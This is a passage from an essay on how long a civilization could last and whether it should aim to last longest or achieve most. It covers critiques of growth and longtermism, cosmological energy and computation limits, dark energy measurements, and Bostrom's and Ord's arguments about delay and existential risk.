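Giving up modern industry would also harm people. Dave Murphy gives the example of insulin, which millions of people need to stay alive. Producing it takes advanced factories, energy and mined materials, and he thinks it would be unethical to knowingly advocate a future without it. Tom Murphy doubts that people will have the choice, because nobody has shown that any society can keep such conveniences for the long term. He accepts that recovering from overshoot "is unlikely to be fun".

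In the fourth part at Resilience, Tom Murphy again judges declines in ecosystems and resource stocks over tens or even hundreds of thousands of years. Dave Murphy replies that a transition lasting another 200 years would be a mere blip on that scale. This is a reasonable answer for a stock that shrinks only a little in two centuries, but not for species, which can die out in far less time and will not come back.

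### Landing the rocket

Tom Murphy and Bostrom agree that the present condition cannot last, but Murphy wants people to scale back. He does not insist that they become hunter-gatherers, and he hopes for new ways of life that combine something of the old and the modern. Read and Torres (2023) also argue against further growth in *Radical Longtermism and the Seduction of Endless Growth*, a review of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill's book defends longtermism, the view that making the distant future go well is a key moral priority of the present. Read and Torres think longtermism is at odds with real long-term thinking.

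Read and Torres mainly argue that faith in technology endangers the future it is supposed to secure. They say that MacAskill treats more technology as the solution to every problem, although the attempt to control nature has already taken the world past six of nine "planetary boundaries", limits meant to mark out safe conditions for humanity. They want people to act on the assumption that humanity may never fully understand the systems it disturbs. Growth would stop under their proposal, but a steady state could still change in many ways. They favour moratoriums on the most dangerous technologies, including artificial general intelligence. They cite the computer scientist Bill Joy, who proposed in 2000 that people stop developing such technologies and pointed to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons.

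Those treaties are encouraging but imperfect examples, since the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing. The charge is still serious for Bostrom, because he thinks people need far more technology even though it creates most of the risk. He could accept a temporary moratorium, since he allows that some technologies may be fatal if they arrive too early, but not a permanent halt well short of technological maturity, which he counts as itself an existential catastrophe.

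In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize the assumptions behind that judgement. They say the study of existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the views that there is value in becoming posthuman, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh everything else. They doubt that most people hold these views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the view about total well-being. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be true, but think it risky to rely on one alone when so much is uncertain.

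Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the assumption that people cannot stop technologies from arriving. Researchers who believe this look for ways to develop dangerous technologies safely and seldom ask how to prevent them. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on it. They also warn of response risk, the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war led to much more official secrecy and gave the president sole power to launch an attack, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that this made anyone safer. Leaders could similarly misuse the idea of a sustainable trajectory by demanding sacrifices now for benefits that nobody alive will be able to check.

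### A billion years without industry

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that soon kills everyone in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. A society that lived this second way until Earth became uninhabitable would be in a sustainable state if anything on Earth can be. But if it could never develop further, it would not be on a sustainable trajectory, because it would have permanently lost most of what humanity could have achieved.

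The reason is that Bostrom compares this society with what humanity could achieve. His figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth fits this society and amounts to 10¹⁸ years of life. He estimates that the part of the universe humanity could reach would support at least 10³⁴ years of human life. The low-technology society achieves about one part in 10¹⁶ of that. It is still better than extinction by 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom describes his types of existential catastrophe as "of comparable seriousness", but his definition does not require them to be equally bad.

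The society looks much more successful on other views of what matters. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to projects that humanity shares, such as justice, knowledge and art. Bostrom thinks an existential catastrophe would end or drastically limit these projects. That is plausible for sciences that need large machines, but people could keep improving their laws and music for a billion years without such machines.

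Read and Torres compare two imaginary worlds. In World A, 20 billion people live at once, ruin everything and die out. In World B, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, 10 billion in all. They prefer World B, and they think longtermists would choose World A because it contains twice as many people. But that choice depends on how long World B lasts. If it lasted a billion years, it would contain about 33 trillion people, more than 1,600 times as many as World A, and even someone who cared only about the number of people would choose it.

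A low-technology society is far from certain to last that long. Cremer and Kemp's best guess for the risk of extinction from natural hazards is between zero and 0.05% per century. At 0.05%, the society would have only an even chance of surviving about 140,000 years. For an even chance of surviving a billion years, the risk would have to be about 7 in 100 million per century. The true risk might be that low, but people without advanced technology could do nothing about an approaching asteroid.

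The society would also have to remain without industry for all that time. Read and Torres cite *The Dawn of Everything*, in which David Graeber and David Wengrow describe peoples who refused to take up farming or later abandoned it. These cases are good evidence that technological advance is not inevitable. They also suggest that people change their minds, so a decision to live without industry would be unlikely to hold for a billion years.

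If people could still reverse that decision, their society would not count as an existential catastrophe. By Bostrom's standard, they could live modestly for a million years and lose very little, provided they could still leave Earth in time. They would need to preserve knowledge they were not using and leave enough ore and concentrated fuel in the ground for a later generation to start again.

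## How long physics leaves usable energy

Physics would limit how long a society could last even if it lived quietly for a million years and then left Earth. Physical processes only move energy around or change its form, so the total never runs out, but free energy, the part that can do work, does. For example, heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can drive an engine, but the engine stops once both reach the same temperature, even though the total energy is unchanged. A civilization can last only while it can find and use such differences.

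### From the brightening Sun to the last black holes

In *A Dying Universe* (1996), Adams and Laughlin worked out the long-term future of stars, galaxies and black holes. They assume that the laws of physics will stay the same for 10¹⁰⁰ years, which they call an article of faith. The table combines their dates with later figures.

| Event | Years from now | What could postpone it or soften its effects |
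|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes too hot for life | 1 billion | Shading Earth, moving it or leaving it |
| The Sun uses up the hydrogen in its core | 5 billion | Removing mass from the Sun, or moving to another star |
| Nearly all other galaxies pass out of reach | 150 billion | Setting out earlier, or bringing matter home |
| Gas for new stars runs out | 1 to 10 trillion | Storing gas, or making only small stars |
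| The smallest of today's stars burn out | More than 10 trillion | Storing gas for later use |
| The galaxy loses its dead stars | 10¹⁵ to 10²⁵ | Gathering the dead stars together |
| Ordinary matter decays, if protons are unstable | 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁰ | Nothing known |
| Black holes evaporate | 10⁶⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ | Merging black holes |

The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years. To offset that, people would have to widen Earth's orbit by about 5%, which takes roughly 1.2 × 10³² joules. Over a billion years that comes to 4 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 300 times the power that civilization uses today but only about 2% of the sunlight that strikes Earth. One way to supply it would be to steer a large asteroid past Jupiter and Earth every few thousand years. Each circuit would transfer a little of Jupiter's orbital energy to Earth, but a steering error could destroy the planet.

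Moving Earth would not help once the Sun failed. Adams and Laughlin estimate that a star like the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion years, and the Sun is already 4.6 billion years old. After its steady burning ends, it will swell into a red giant and later shrink to a white dwarf, a dense, cooling remnant. Smaller stars last much longer, because a star's lifetime varies roughly as its mass to the power of −3 or −4. A star with half the Sun's mass therefore burns for 80 to 160 billion years.

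In principle, people could extend the Sun's life by removing some of its gas. Removing half of the Sun's mass would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in 12 to 16 million years, which is little compared with the time gained. But the remaining Sun would be only a sixteenth to a thirty-second as bright as it is now, so Earth would freeze unless people moved it four to six times closer. The Sun also would not last as long as a new star of that size, because it has already burned much of the hydrogen in its core.

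Settling near a small star would be simpler for any civilization that could reach one. About 80% of the stars that have ever formed have hardly begun to age, and the smallest, with 8% of the Sun's mass, burn for more than 11 trillion years. These small stars mix their contents so thoroughly that they can use nearly all their hydrogen. After the gas for new stars has run out, a few stars will still form from collisions between brown dwarfs, which are too small to burn hydrogen. Adams and Laughlin also suggest that gas enriched with heavy elements might produce "frozen stars", with clouds of ice and a surface near 0°C, that would be less than a thousandth as bright as today's dimmest stars.

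The later dates are much less certain. Chance encounters will eventually fling most dead stars out of the galaxy and send the rest into its central black hole. If protons decay, which nobody has observed, white dwarfs and planets will slowly disappear. Adams and Laughlin considered decay times from 10³⁰ years upwards. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses a minimum of 10³⁴ years. Black holes lose mass by giving off a very faint glow called Hawking radiation. One with the Sun's mass would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. The time grows with the cube of the mass, so a black hole formed by merging two equal ones would last nearly eight times as long as either.

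The largest correction since 1996 came in 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Adams and Laughlin had treated this as one of several possibilities. The acceleration barely changes the dates for stars, but it greatly reduces how much matter any one civilization could ever use.

Even so, a civilization of modest size would have plenty of energy for a trillion years. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). At that rate, an asteroid about 40 kilometres across could supply the world's present power use for a trillion years, if people had a black hole to drop it into and could collect the light. Energy would seriously limit only a civilization that wanted to grow enormously or last for ever.

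### How much of the universe is within reach

Cosmologists attribute the accelerating expansion of space to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology, its density stays constant as space expands. Distances between groups of galaxies will then eventually double every 12 billion years, while gravity keeps each group together. A ship can never reach a galaxy that starts too far away, because the remaining distance grows faster than any ship can travel.

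Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years. This reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Astronomers can see regions that are now 46.4 billion light-years away, but only as they were long ago. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies in view are still within reach. Some reachable galaxies are already receding faster than light, but light leaving Earth today can still catch them because the expansion of space carries it outwards too.

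Each year, the edge of the reachable universe moves inwards by about one light-year, and about three galaxies pass out of reach for ever. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would put 0.02% of it out of reach, 100 million years 2%, a billion years 20% and 10 billion years 80%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, will remain within reach.

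He concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion, although the moral cost of delay depends on what one values. Speed matters much more than an early start. Ships that average half the speed of light can reach only half as far as light, and so only an eighth of the volume. A fleet travelling at nearly light speed could leave 10 billion years late and still reach more galaxies than a half-speed fleet that left today. At a tenth of light speed, ships could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as at light speed, which is still about 20 million.

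A civilization that wants its explorers to report back can use even less, because their messages have to return before the distance grows too great. The explorers can travel at most half as far as light could, which leaves about 2 billion galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization could bring home up to 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, a large collection of galaxy groups, but would use up more than 90% of the reachable mass in the process. If dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, could not serve as fuel, the civilization would gather at least a hundred times less.

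### What it costs to erase a bit

Anything that thinks or computes has to process information, so the physics of information sets a limit on how much a civilization can do with its energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified the minimum cost. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whichever it held. Two possible states become one, so the cell's disorder, or entropy, falls. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least the same amount has to go somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature *T*, the machine must give them at least this much heat:

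*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and kelvins count degrees above absolute zero. The colder the surroundings, the less energy each erasure needs.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Energy per erased bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Space today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |
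| Space in a few hundred billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| The final temperature of space | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

Radiation left over from the early universe gives space a temperature, which falls as space expands. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the temperature cannot fall to zero. Every observer in such a universe has a horizon, beyond which events can never affect them, and theory predicts that this horizon gives off radiation much as a black hole does. Sandberg and colleagues put the horizon's temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K and calculate that the leftover radiation will cool to that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years.

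A computer can avoid the energy loss set by Landauer's limit for as long as it erases nothing. It can keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer and then run its steps backwards until its memory returns to its starting state. Physicists call this reversible computing, and thermodynamics allows it. But heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and a machine that corrects such errors must eventually erase its record of them. A finite supply of energy is therefore enough for only a finite number of corrections, unless the energy needed for each one can keep falling forever.

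### Thinking for ever on a finite supply

Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that the cost could keep falling. His paper, *Time Without End*, considered a universe that expands for ever without speeding up, so that nothing stops it from cooling. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, set out his reasoning before criticizing it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness depends on how a mind is organized and not on what it is made of, so a mind could move into whatever material works best in the cold.
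2. If such a mind and its surroundings cool by some factor, everything in it slows by the same factor. At half the temperature, it thinks half as fast.
3. Each thought also needs half as much energy, so the mind runs on a quarter of the power.
4. By cooling at the right pace, a mind can have an unlimited number of thoughts and use only a limited amount of energy.

Suppose the temperature falls with time *t* as *t*^(−*p*). The total amount of thought is then the integral of *t*^(−*p*), which grows without limit if *p* is at most 1. The total energy used is the integral of *t*^(−2*p*), which stays finite if *p* is more than 1/2. If *p* is more than 1/2 and at most 1, endless thought therefore seems possible on a finite supply of energy.

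Dyson found that waste heat rules out this version. As a mind gets colder, the heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. His formula puts that temperature at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ K for a mind with the complexity of a human being and as many electrons as a human body. Extra matter would lower the limit only so far, because the supply of matter is also finite.

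His solution was for the mind to hibernate, waking for a while and then sleeping for longer and longer periods while its heat drains away. If the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature, which falls as *t*^(−*p*), total thought is the integral of *t*^(−2*p*) and total energy use is the integral of *t*^(−3*p*). Thought is unlimited if *p* is at most 1/2, and energy use is finite if *p* is more than 1/3.

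With *p* at 0.4, for example, each thousandfold increase in the civilization's age would eventually cut its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake to a sixteenth. Its total thinking would roughly quadruple, and its remaining energy would fall to a quarter. It would never run out of energy, because its consumption would shrink along with its reserves. Nothing would seem slow to the mind, since it would sleep through the gaps and its thoughts would all slow down together.

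### Why an accelerating universe defeats the scheme

Dyson's scheme needs temperatures that can fall without limit, but the horizon sets a minimum. Krauss and Starkman point out that a radiator in an accelerating universe would eventually settle at the horizon's temperature. A mind could stay colder only by running a refrigerator, which uses more energy than the lower temperature saves. It also could not use the horizon's heat as an energy source, because cooling a body so that the radiation can warm it again takes more energy than the mind could recover.

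Once the temperature stops falling, each moment of thought requires a fixed minimum amount of energy. On Dyson's scaling, that minimum is *kQT*, where *Q* measures the complexity of the mind and is about 10²³ for a human. At the horizon temperature, a second of human experience would require about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ joules. A single joule could therefore sustain nearly 10²² years of experience, if a mind could run in such cold. A finite supply of energy would still sustain only a finite number of moments.

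The same reasoning explains an estimate that Bostrom takes from Krauss and Starkman, that a civilization could perform up to 10¹²¹ irreversible computations. An irreversible computation erases information, so the maximum is the available energy divided by *kT* ln 2 at the lowest possible temperature. Sandberg and colleagues list the mass that ships travelling at 99% of light speed could reach, which includes about 3.4 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of ordinary matter, equivalent to 3.1 × 10⁶⁸ joules. Dividing that energy by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, the value of *kT* ln 2 at that temperature, gives 1.2 × 10¹²¹ computations. Dark matter would raise the total nearly sevenfold if anyone could convert it into usable energy.

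This figure is an upper limit and a poor forecast, because it assumes that people convert all the matter they reach into energy, lose none of it and build machines that work at 10⁻³⁰ K. Most ordinary matter is thin gas between the galaxies, which may be impossible to collect. Using only stars, planets and black holes would cut the total to about 7 × 10¹¹⁹, and slower ships would cut it further.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that life would eventually end even in a universe without a horizon temperature. They think no civilization could collect more than a finite amount of energy, because matter and radiation thin out faster than machines could gather them. The expansion of space would eventually outpace a machine that drew matter in by gravity, for example. Hibernation would also require an alarm clock, which uses power and, if made from a finite amount of matter, will sooner or later fail.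 If it failed while everyone was asleep, nobody would wake to repair it. Adding backup clocks, like the backup settlements that Sandberg and Armstrong studied, would keep lowering the risk only while there was matter to build them.

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument is that a finite machine has a finite number of distinct states, so it must eventually either erase something to make room for new thoughts or repeat old ones. They allow that endless repetition might be possible, but do not count it as life. Dyson accepted that permanent acceleration would defeat his scheme but resisted this wider conclusion. He thought the argument treated minds as digital computers, and that an analog mind, which works with continuously varying quantities, might avoid this limit.

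The horizon argument is strong if dark energy stays constant, because it assumes little more than a minimum temperature and a finite supply of energy. The wider arguments depend more on what a mind is and how well anything can be built. Neither kind of argument rules out a civilization lasting a trillion years. Krauss and Starkman themselves estimate that life with a metabolism like ours could, in principle, find enough energy for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

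### Whether to wait for a colder universe

If erasing a bit will take about 10³⁰ times less energy in the distant future, using energy now looks extremely wasteful. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations may therefore gather their resources early, then sleep until space is colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offer it as a possible reason why nobody has seen any aliens. By their figures, the mass of Earth alone would power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could power today.

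They acknowledge practical limits that shrink the gain. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, so further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable. Stopping there would reduce the gain from 10³⁰ to about 270 million. Extreme cold also makes it hard to shed heat. At 10⁻³⁰ K, a computer the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. A civilization would also have to survive the wait and guard its stores against accidents and thieves.

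Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, raise the more basic objection that computers do not need to send their entropy into the background radiation. A civilization with a hot block and a cold block could use the heat flowing between them to run an engine, use the engine to erase bits, and put the unwanted entropy into the cold block. This works until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the blocks were from that state at the start, not on the temperature of space.

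No heat has escaped into space, so the civilization has lost nothing it could have gained by waiting. It can still use the blocks, now at a single temperature, as a source of heat when the universe is colder. The present universe is full of differences like the one the blocks had. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it.

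In that special case, the gain is real. Let *R* be the temperature of the civilization's matter divided by that of space. If its capacity to hold heat stays constant, the number of bits it can erase by letting its matter cool is proportional to

*R* − 1 − ln *R*

Matter at 300 K surrounded by space at 2.7 K gives about 105 on this scale. If the civilization waits roughly 80 billion years, until space is a hundred times colder, it gets about 11,100. If it starts at once and keeps its matter at the temperature of space as space slowly cools, it gets the same 105 and almost nothing afterwards, because tiny temperature differences yield very little work. Bennett and colleagues suggest that even then it could do some work without waiting, by sealing part of the background radiation in a container and using that as a new place to put entropy.

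Bennett and colleagues have the better argument about the universe as it is now, and they report that Sandberg confirmed they had summarized his reasoning fairly. Stars radiate heat into space whether or not a civilization is active, so one that wanted to save free energy would have to start by controlling them, which gives it a reason to be active early. However, anyone who simply radiates waste heat into space today, as people on Earth do, gives up work that the same energy could do later. Both sides rely on simplified models. Bennett and colleagues leave out the falling density of the background radiation and the limits of insulation, and they say that a more realistic model might remove the benefit of waiting even in their special case.

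The dispute is about whether a civilization must stay idle for a trillion years to get near the ceiling of 10¹²¹. If Bennett and colleagues are right, it could do a great deal in the meantime without reducing what it can do later. The ceiling stays the same either way, because it already assumes that the heat is finally released at the horizon temperature.

### Is dark energy changing?

Every date and limit that depends on the horizon assumes that dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy's behaviour with *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord notes that if *w* stayed anywhere between −1 and −1/3, expansion would still accelerate and only a finite number of galaxies would be reachable. Outside that range, the future could be very different.

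The main evidence for a change comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which measures how much the light from distant galaxies has stretched on its way to Earth. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be separated by a particular distance, which has grown with the universe to about 500 million light-years today. Researchers compare how large this distance looks at different periods to work out how fast space was expanding and how dark energy was affecting the expansion.

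Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech account of the project, gives the strength of the evidence against constant dark energy in standard deviations (σ). If dark energy were constant, a 3σ result would arise by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually ask for 5σ, about once in 1.7 million tries, before they claim a discovery.

| Data | 2024 results | 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
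| DESI with the background radiation | 2.6σ | 3.1σ |
| With supernovae added | 2.5σ to 3.9σ | 2.8σ to 4.2σ |

The 2025 DESI results used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some distant galaxies), up from 6 million in 2024. The evidence that dark energy changes over time grew slightly stronger, as would be expected if the effect is real. But the 2025 DESI data alone disagree with constant dark energy by only 2.3σ. The strongest results also include supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness is used to measure distance, and they depend on which supernova catalogue researchers add.

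More data will not fix an error in how researchers measure those distances. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee compared one supernova catalogue with DESI's distances and found that the two did not match as they should under general relativity, according to takoekino.pro's *Космологи усомнились в признаках меняющейся темной энергии*. When they allowed for the mismatch, the signal of changing dark energy weakened enough for constant dark energy to fit again. Their work is a good reason to wait before revising cosmology, though it does not refute DESI.

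The evidence since then is mixed. *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (Space Daily, 2026) describes a 2026 result that moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In November 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that the final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model. The same day, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quoted the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced that the universe may be expanding in an unexpected way. A real departure from the standard model now looks quite possible, but nobody has established one.

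*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists three possible outcomes if dark energy changes over time. Dark energy might regain its strength and tear everything apart in a "Big Rip". It might fade almost to nothing, and the universe would then neither rip apart nor collapse. Or its density might become negative, and the universe would collapse in a "Big Crunch".

*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) calculates when the crunch would happen. In its model, dark energy consists of a field of hypothetical very light particles called axions and a constant that can be negative. If the universe's total energy density today is 1, the best fit gives 0.28 to matter, 2.33 to the axion field and −1.61 to the constant. As space expands, matter thins out and the field loses energy, while the constant stays the same. Expansion stops when matter and the field together have fallen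 to 1.61. In the full calculation, this happens about 11 billion years from now, when distances between galaxies are 1.69 times as large as today. The universe then shrinks and ends about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33 billion.

If the universe collapsed on that schedule, no civilization could last trillions of years, however carefully it used its energy. The Sun would die before the collapse, but the smallest stars would have used less than 1% of their fuel by then. Planning to wait trillions of years for space to cool would be pointless, because a shrinking universe heats up.

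The date is much less certain than its precision suggests. Luu and colleagues say the data barely constrain the negative constant. A constant of zero also fits, and so does ordinary positive dark energy without any axions, though less well in their analysis. In either case the universe would expand forever. They also fixed one property of the axion field in advance, and the calculation assumes the signal of changing dark energy is real. Schilling calls a crunch a remote possibility.

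If dark energy instead faded completely, expansion would stop accelerating, more galaxies might come within reach, and the horizon would no longer keep space above a fixed temperature. This would remove the strongest objection to Dyson's scheme, but finite energy, broken clocks and limited memory would still be problems.

DESI has mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. The full analysis is expected in 2027, according to Centrum.cz, and the Croatian report *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju* (tportal) says the instrument will keep observing until about 2028. Even in Luu and colleagues' best fit, expansion continues for another 11 billion years, so astronomers have time to learn which future to expect long before anyone must plan for it.

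## Lasting longest or achieving most

A civilization with a limited supply of energy could use it sparingly and last as long as physics allows, or use it faster and do more in less time. People who talk about sustaining value might want to keep something valuable in existence for as long as possible, or they might want the greatest total value, added up over the whole of history. A civilization that died out next century would do badly by both standards, but one that barely survived for a trillion years would do very well by the first and very badly by the second.

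Owe and Baum see sustainability as only a minimum standard and optimization, or achieving the most value, as a higher ideal. They argue that a generation would waste a massive opportunity if it left its descendants able to meet their basic needs but do nothing more. For now, both aims require people to protect civilization from threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Later, they differ on when and how far to expand into space. Life from Earth can outlast the planet if people settle a few places elsewhere within roughly a billion years, but anyone who wants the most value would have settlers leave much earlier and spread much further.

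### Upkeep and everything else

An invented example shows how the two aims can conflict even if nobody leaves home. Suppose a civilization has a store of energy *E*, needs *m* a year just to survive, and spends a further *c* a year on whatever makes survival worthwhile. Its store lasts *E*/(*m* + *c*) years. Suppose also that each year's value is the square root of *c*, so that four times the spending brings only twice the value. The total value is then

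*E*√*c* / (*m* + *c*)

Total value is greatest when *c* = *m*, meaning the civilization spends as much on living well as on staying alive. It then lasts half as long as it could. The table uses a store of a trillion units and an upkeep of one unit a year. Its last column shows the results if value is instead proportional to spending.

| Yearly spending beyond upkeep | Years the store lasts | Total value, square root | Total value, proportional |
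|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 900 billion | 300 billion | 100 billion |
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 9 | 100 billion | 300 billion | 900 billion |
| 99 | 10 billion | 99.5 billion | 990 billion |

If value is proportional to spending, using energy as fast as possible is always best, because a shorter life wastes less of it on upkeep. More generally, if yearly spending *c* produces value *c*^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, the best lifespan is 1 − *a* times the longest possible one. That is 90% of the maximum when *a* is 0.1 and 10% when *a* is 0.9.

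The right value of *a* depends on how the extra energy is used. If it makes a fixed number of people better off, each further unit probably adds less value than the one before. If it supports more people who are all equally happy, value may rise in proportion to energy use.

The example gives no value to bare survival, which is too harsh. If a year of bare upkeep were worth one unit, the best plan under the square-root rule would last about 850 billion years. A risk of destruction shortens the best plan. If that risk were one in a billion each year and bare survival had no value, the best steady rate of use would empty the store in about 1.25 billion years, because the civilization would probably not survive to use anything it saved for much later.

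Years may also be a poor measure of how much life a civilization contains. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts simulated lives by the computing they require. By that count, a digital mind that ran the same computation at a thousandth of the speed would last a thousand times longer but think no more thoughts. A civilization of such minds could reach a trillion years just by running slowly. That would add nothing to its total experience unless computing needed less energy in a colder universe, and meanwhile the civilization would have to continue to spend resources on repairs and defence.

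### The cost of delay

Bostrom's main subject is the value that people lose by settling space later than they could. He assumes a total view, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being and an extra happy life makes the world better. He then estimates how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, could support:

1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. With very advanced technology, the energy of each star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second.
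3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds.
4. The whole supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ minds, and each century of delay loses about that many lives of a hundred years.

Even if simulated people are impossible, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives, assuming an average star could support ten billion biological humans. Bostrom admits that the exact numbers are uncertain, but his argument requires only that they be huge.

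Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up technological progress, despite the losses from delayed settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the future holds a billion years of roughly constant value, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, but extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years. The reachable universe is shrinking, but this does not change the conclusion, because Ord estimates that a delay of 50 million years would put only about 1% of it out of reach.

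Bostrom overstates his case when he says that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens. By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk by one in a trillion is worth only about nine hours of delay. His argument favours safety because people can plausibly affect the risk by much more than that. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used his title phrase for the loss from delay, but later writers often use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion.

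Owe and Baum describe a similar trade-off for advanced AI. Developers would ideally take the time to make it safe, but a delay also postpones any help it could give against other threats. Owe and Baum suggest that work on those threats can give developers more time to be careful.

### Four ways to change the future

Settling space earlier is one way to increase the value of the future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares several, using a graph of the value humanity produces each year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Achieving most means making this area as large as possible, whereas lasting longest only requires extending the curve as far into the future as possible. An extra year at the end may add very little value if people have only enough resources to survive.

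Ord describes four simple changes to the curve:

- An advancement makes everything happen earlier by a fixed amount of time.
- A speed-up makes everything happen faster by a constant factor.
- A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every future year.
- An enhancement raises the value of every future year by the same percentage.

Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the end, *v̄* the average value of a year, and *T* the number of years left. In an example with invented numbers, these are 1, 120, 100 and one million, so the whole future is worth 100 million. The table shows how much value each change adds. For the advancement and the speed-up, the result depends on whether the end comes at a fixed date, such as when a star dies, or comes earlier along with everything else, as it might if people eventually invent something that destroys them.

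| Change | Added value, fixed end date | Added value, end date moves |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | *v*ₑ − *v*₀ = 119 | −*v*₀ = −1 |
| Speed-up of 1% | (*v*ₑ − *v̄*)(1 − 1/1.01)*T* ≈ 198,000 | −*v̄*(1 − 1/1.01)*T* ≈ −990,000 |
| Gain of one unit a year | *T* = 1,000,000 | Does not apply |
| Enhancement of 1% | 0.01*v̄T* = 1,000,000 | Does not apply |

If the end date is fixed, an advancement of one year in effect replaces a year like the present with an extra year at the end. If the end also comes a year earlier, people lose a year. Neither result depends on *T*, so an advancement is worth no more in a long future than in a short one that ends at the same level. Ord classes the earlier settlement of space that Bostrom discusses as a temporary advancement, because it brings humanity's growth forward without changing when the final decline comes as the stars burn out.

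Reducing the risk of extinction works much like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8% increases the expected value of the future by 1%, however long or good that future would be. If humanity has a million years left, Ord estimates that a one-year advancement is about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

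He also asks whether a change would have happened anyway. A scientist who makes a discovery usually only brings it forward, because someone else would have made it eventually. Even farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought progress forward without permanently speeding it up. Preventing extinction is more likely to make a permanent difference because extinction is irreversible. An enhancement might last if, for example, people improved the values that guide society just before those values became impossible to change.

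This comparison helps explain why *Beyond Existential Risk* objects to making survival the only priority. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if nearly every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures fall in between, making a surviving civilization 1% better could be worth as much as making it 1% more likely to survive.

Ord's method works only if people can measure value at least roughly and add up the value of different times. It therefore excludes the view that each extra life matters less as the total number of people who have ever lived grows. On that view, the tenth trillion years could add much less value than the first, even if people were just as happy.

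### Whether later years count as much

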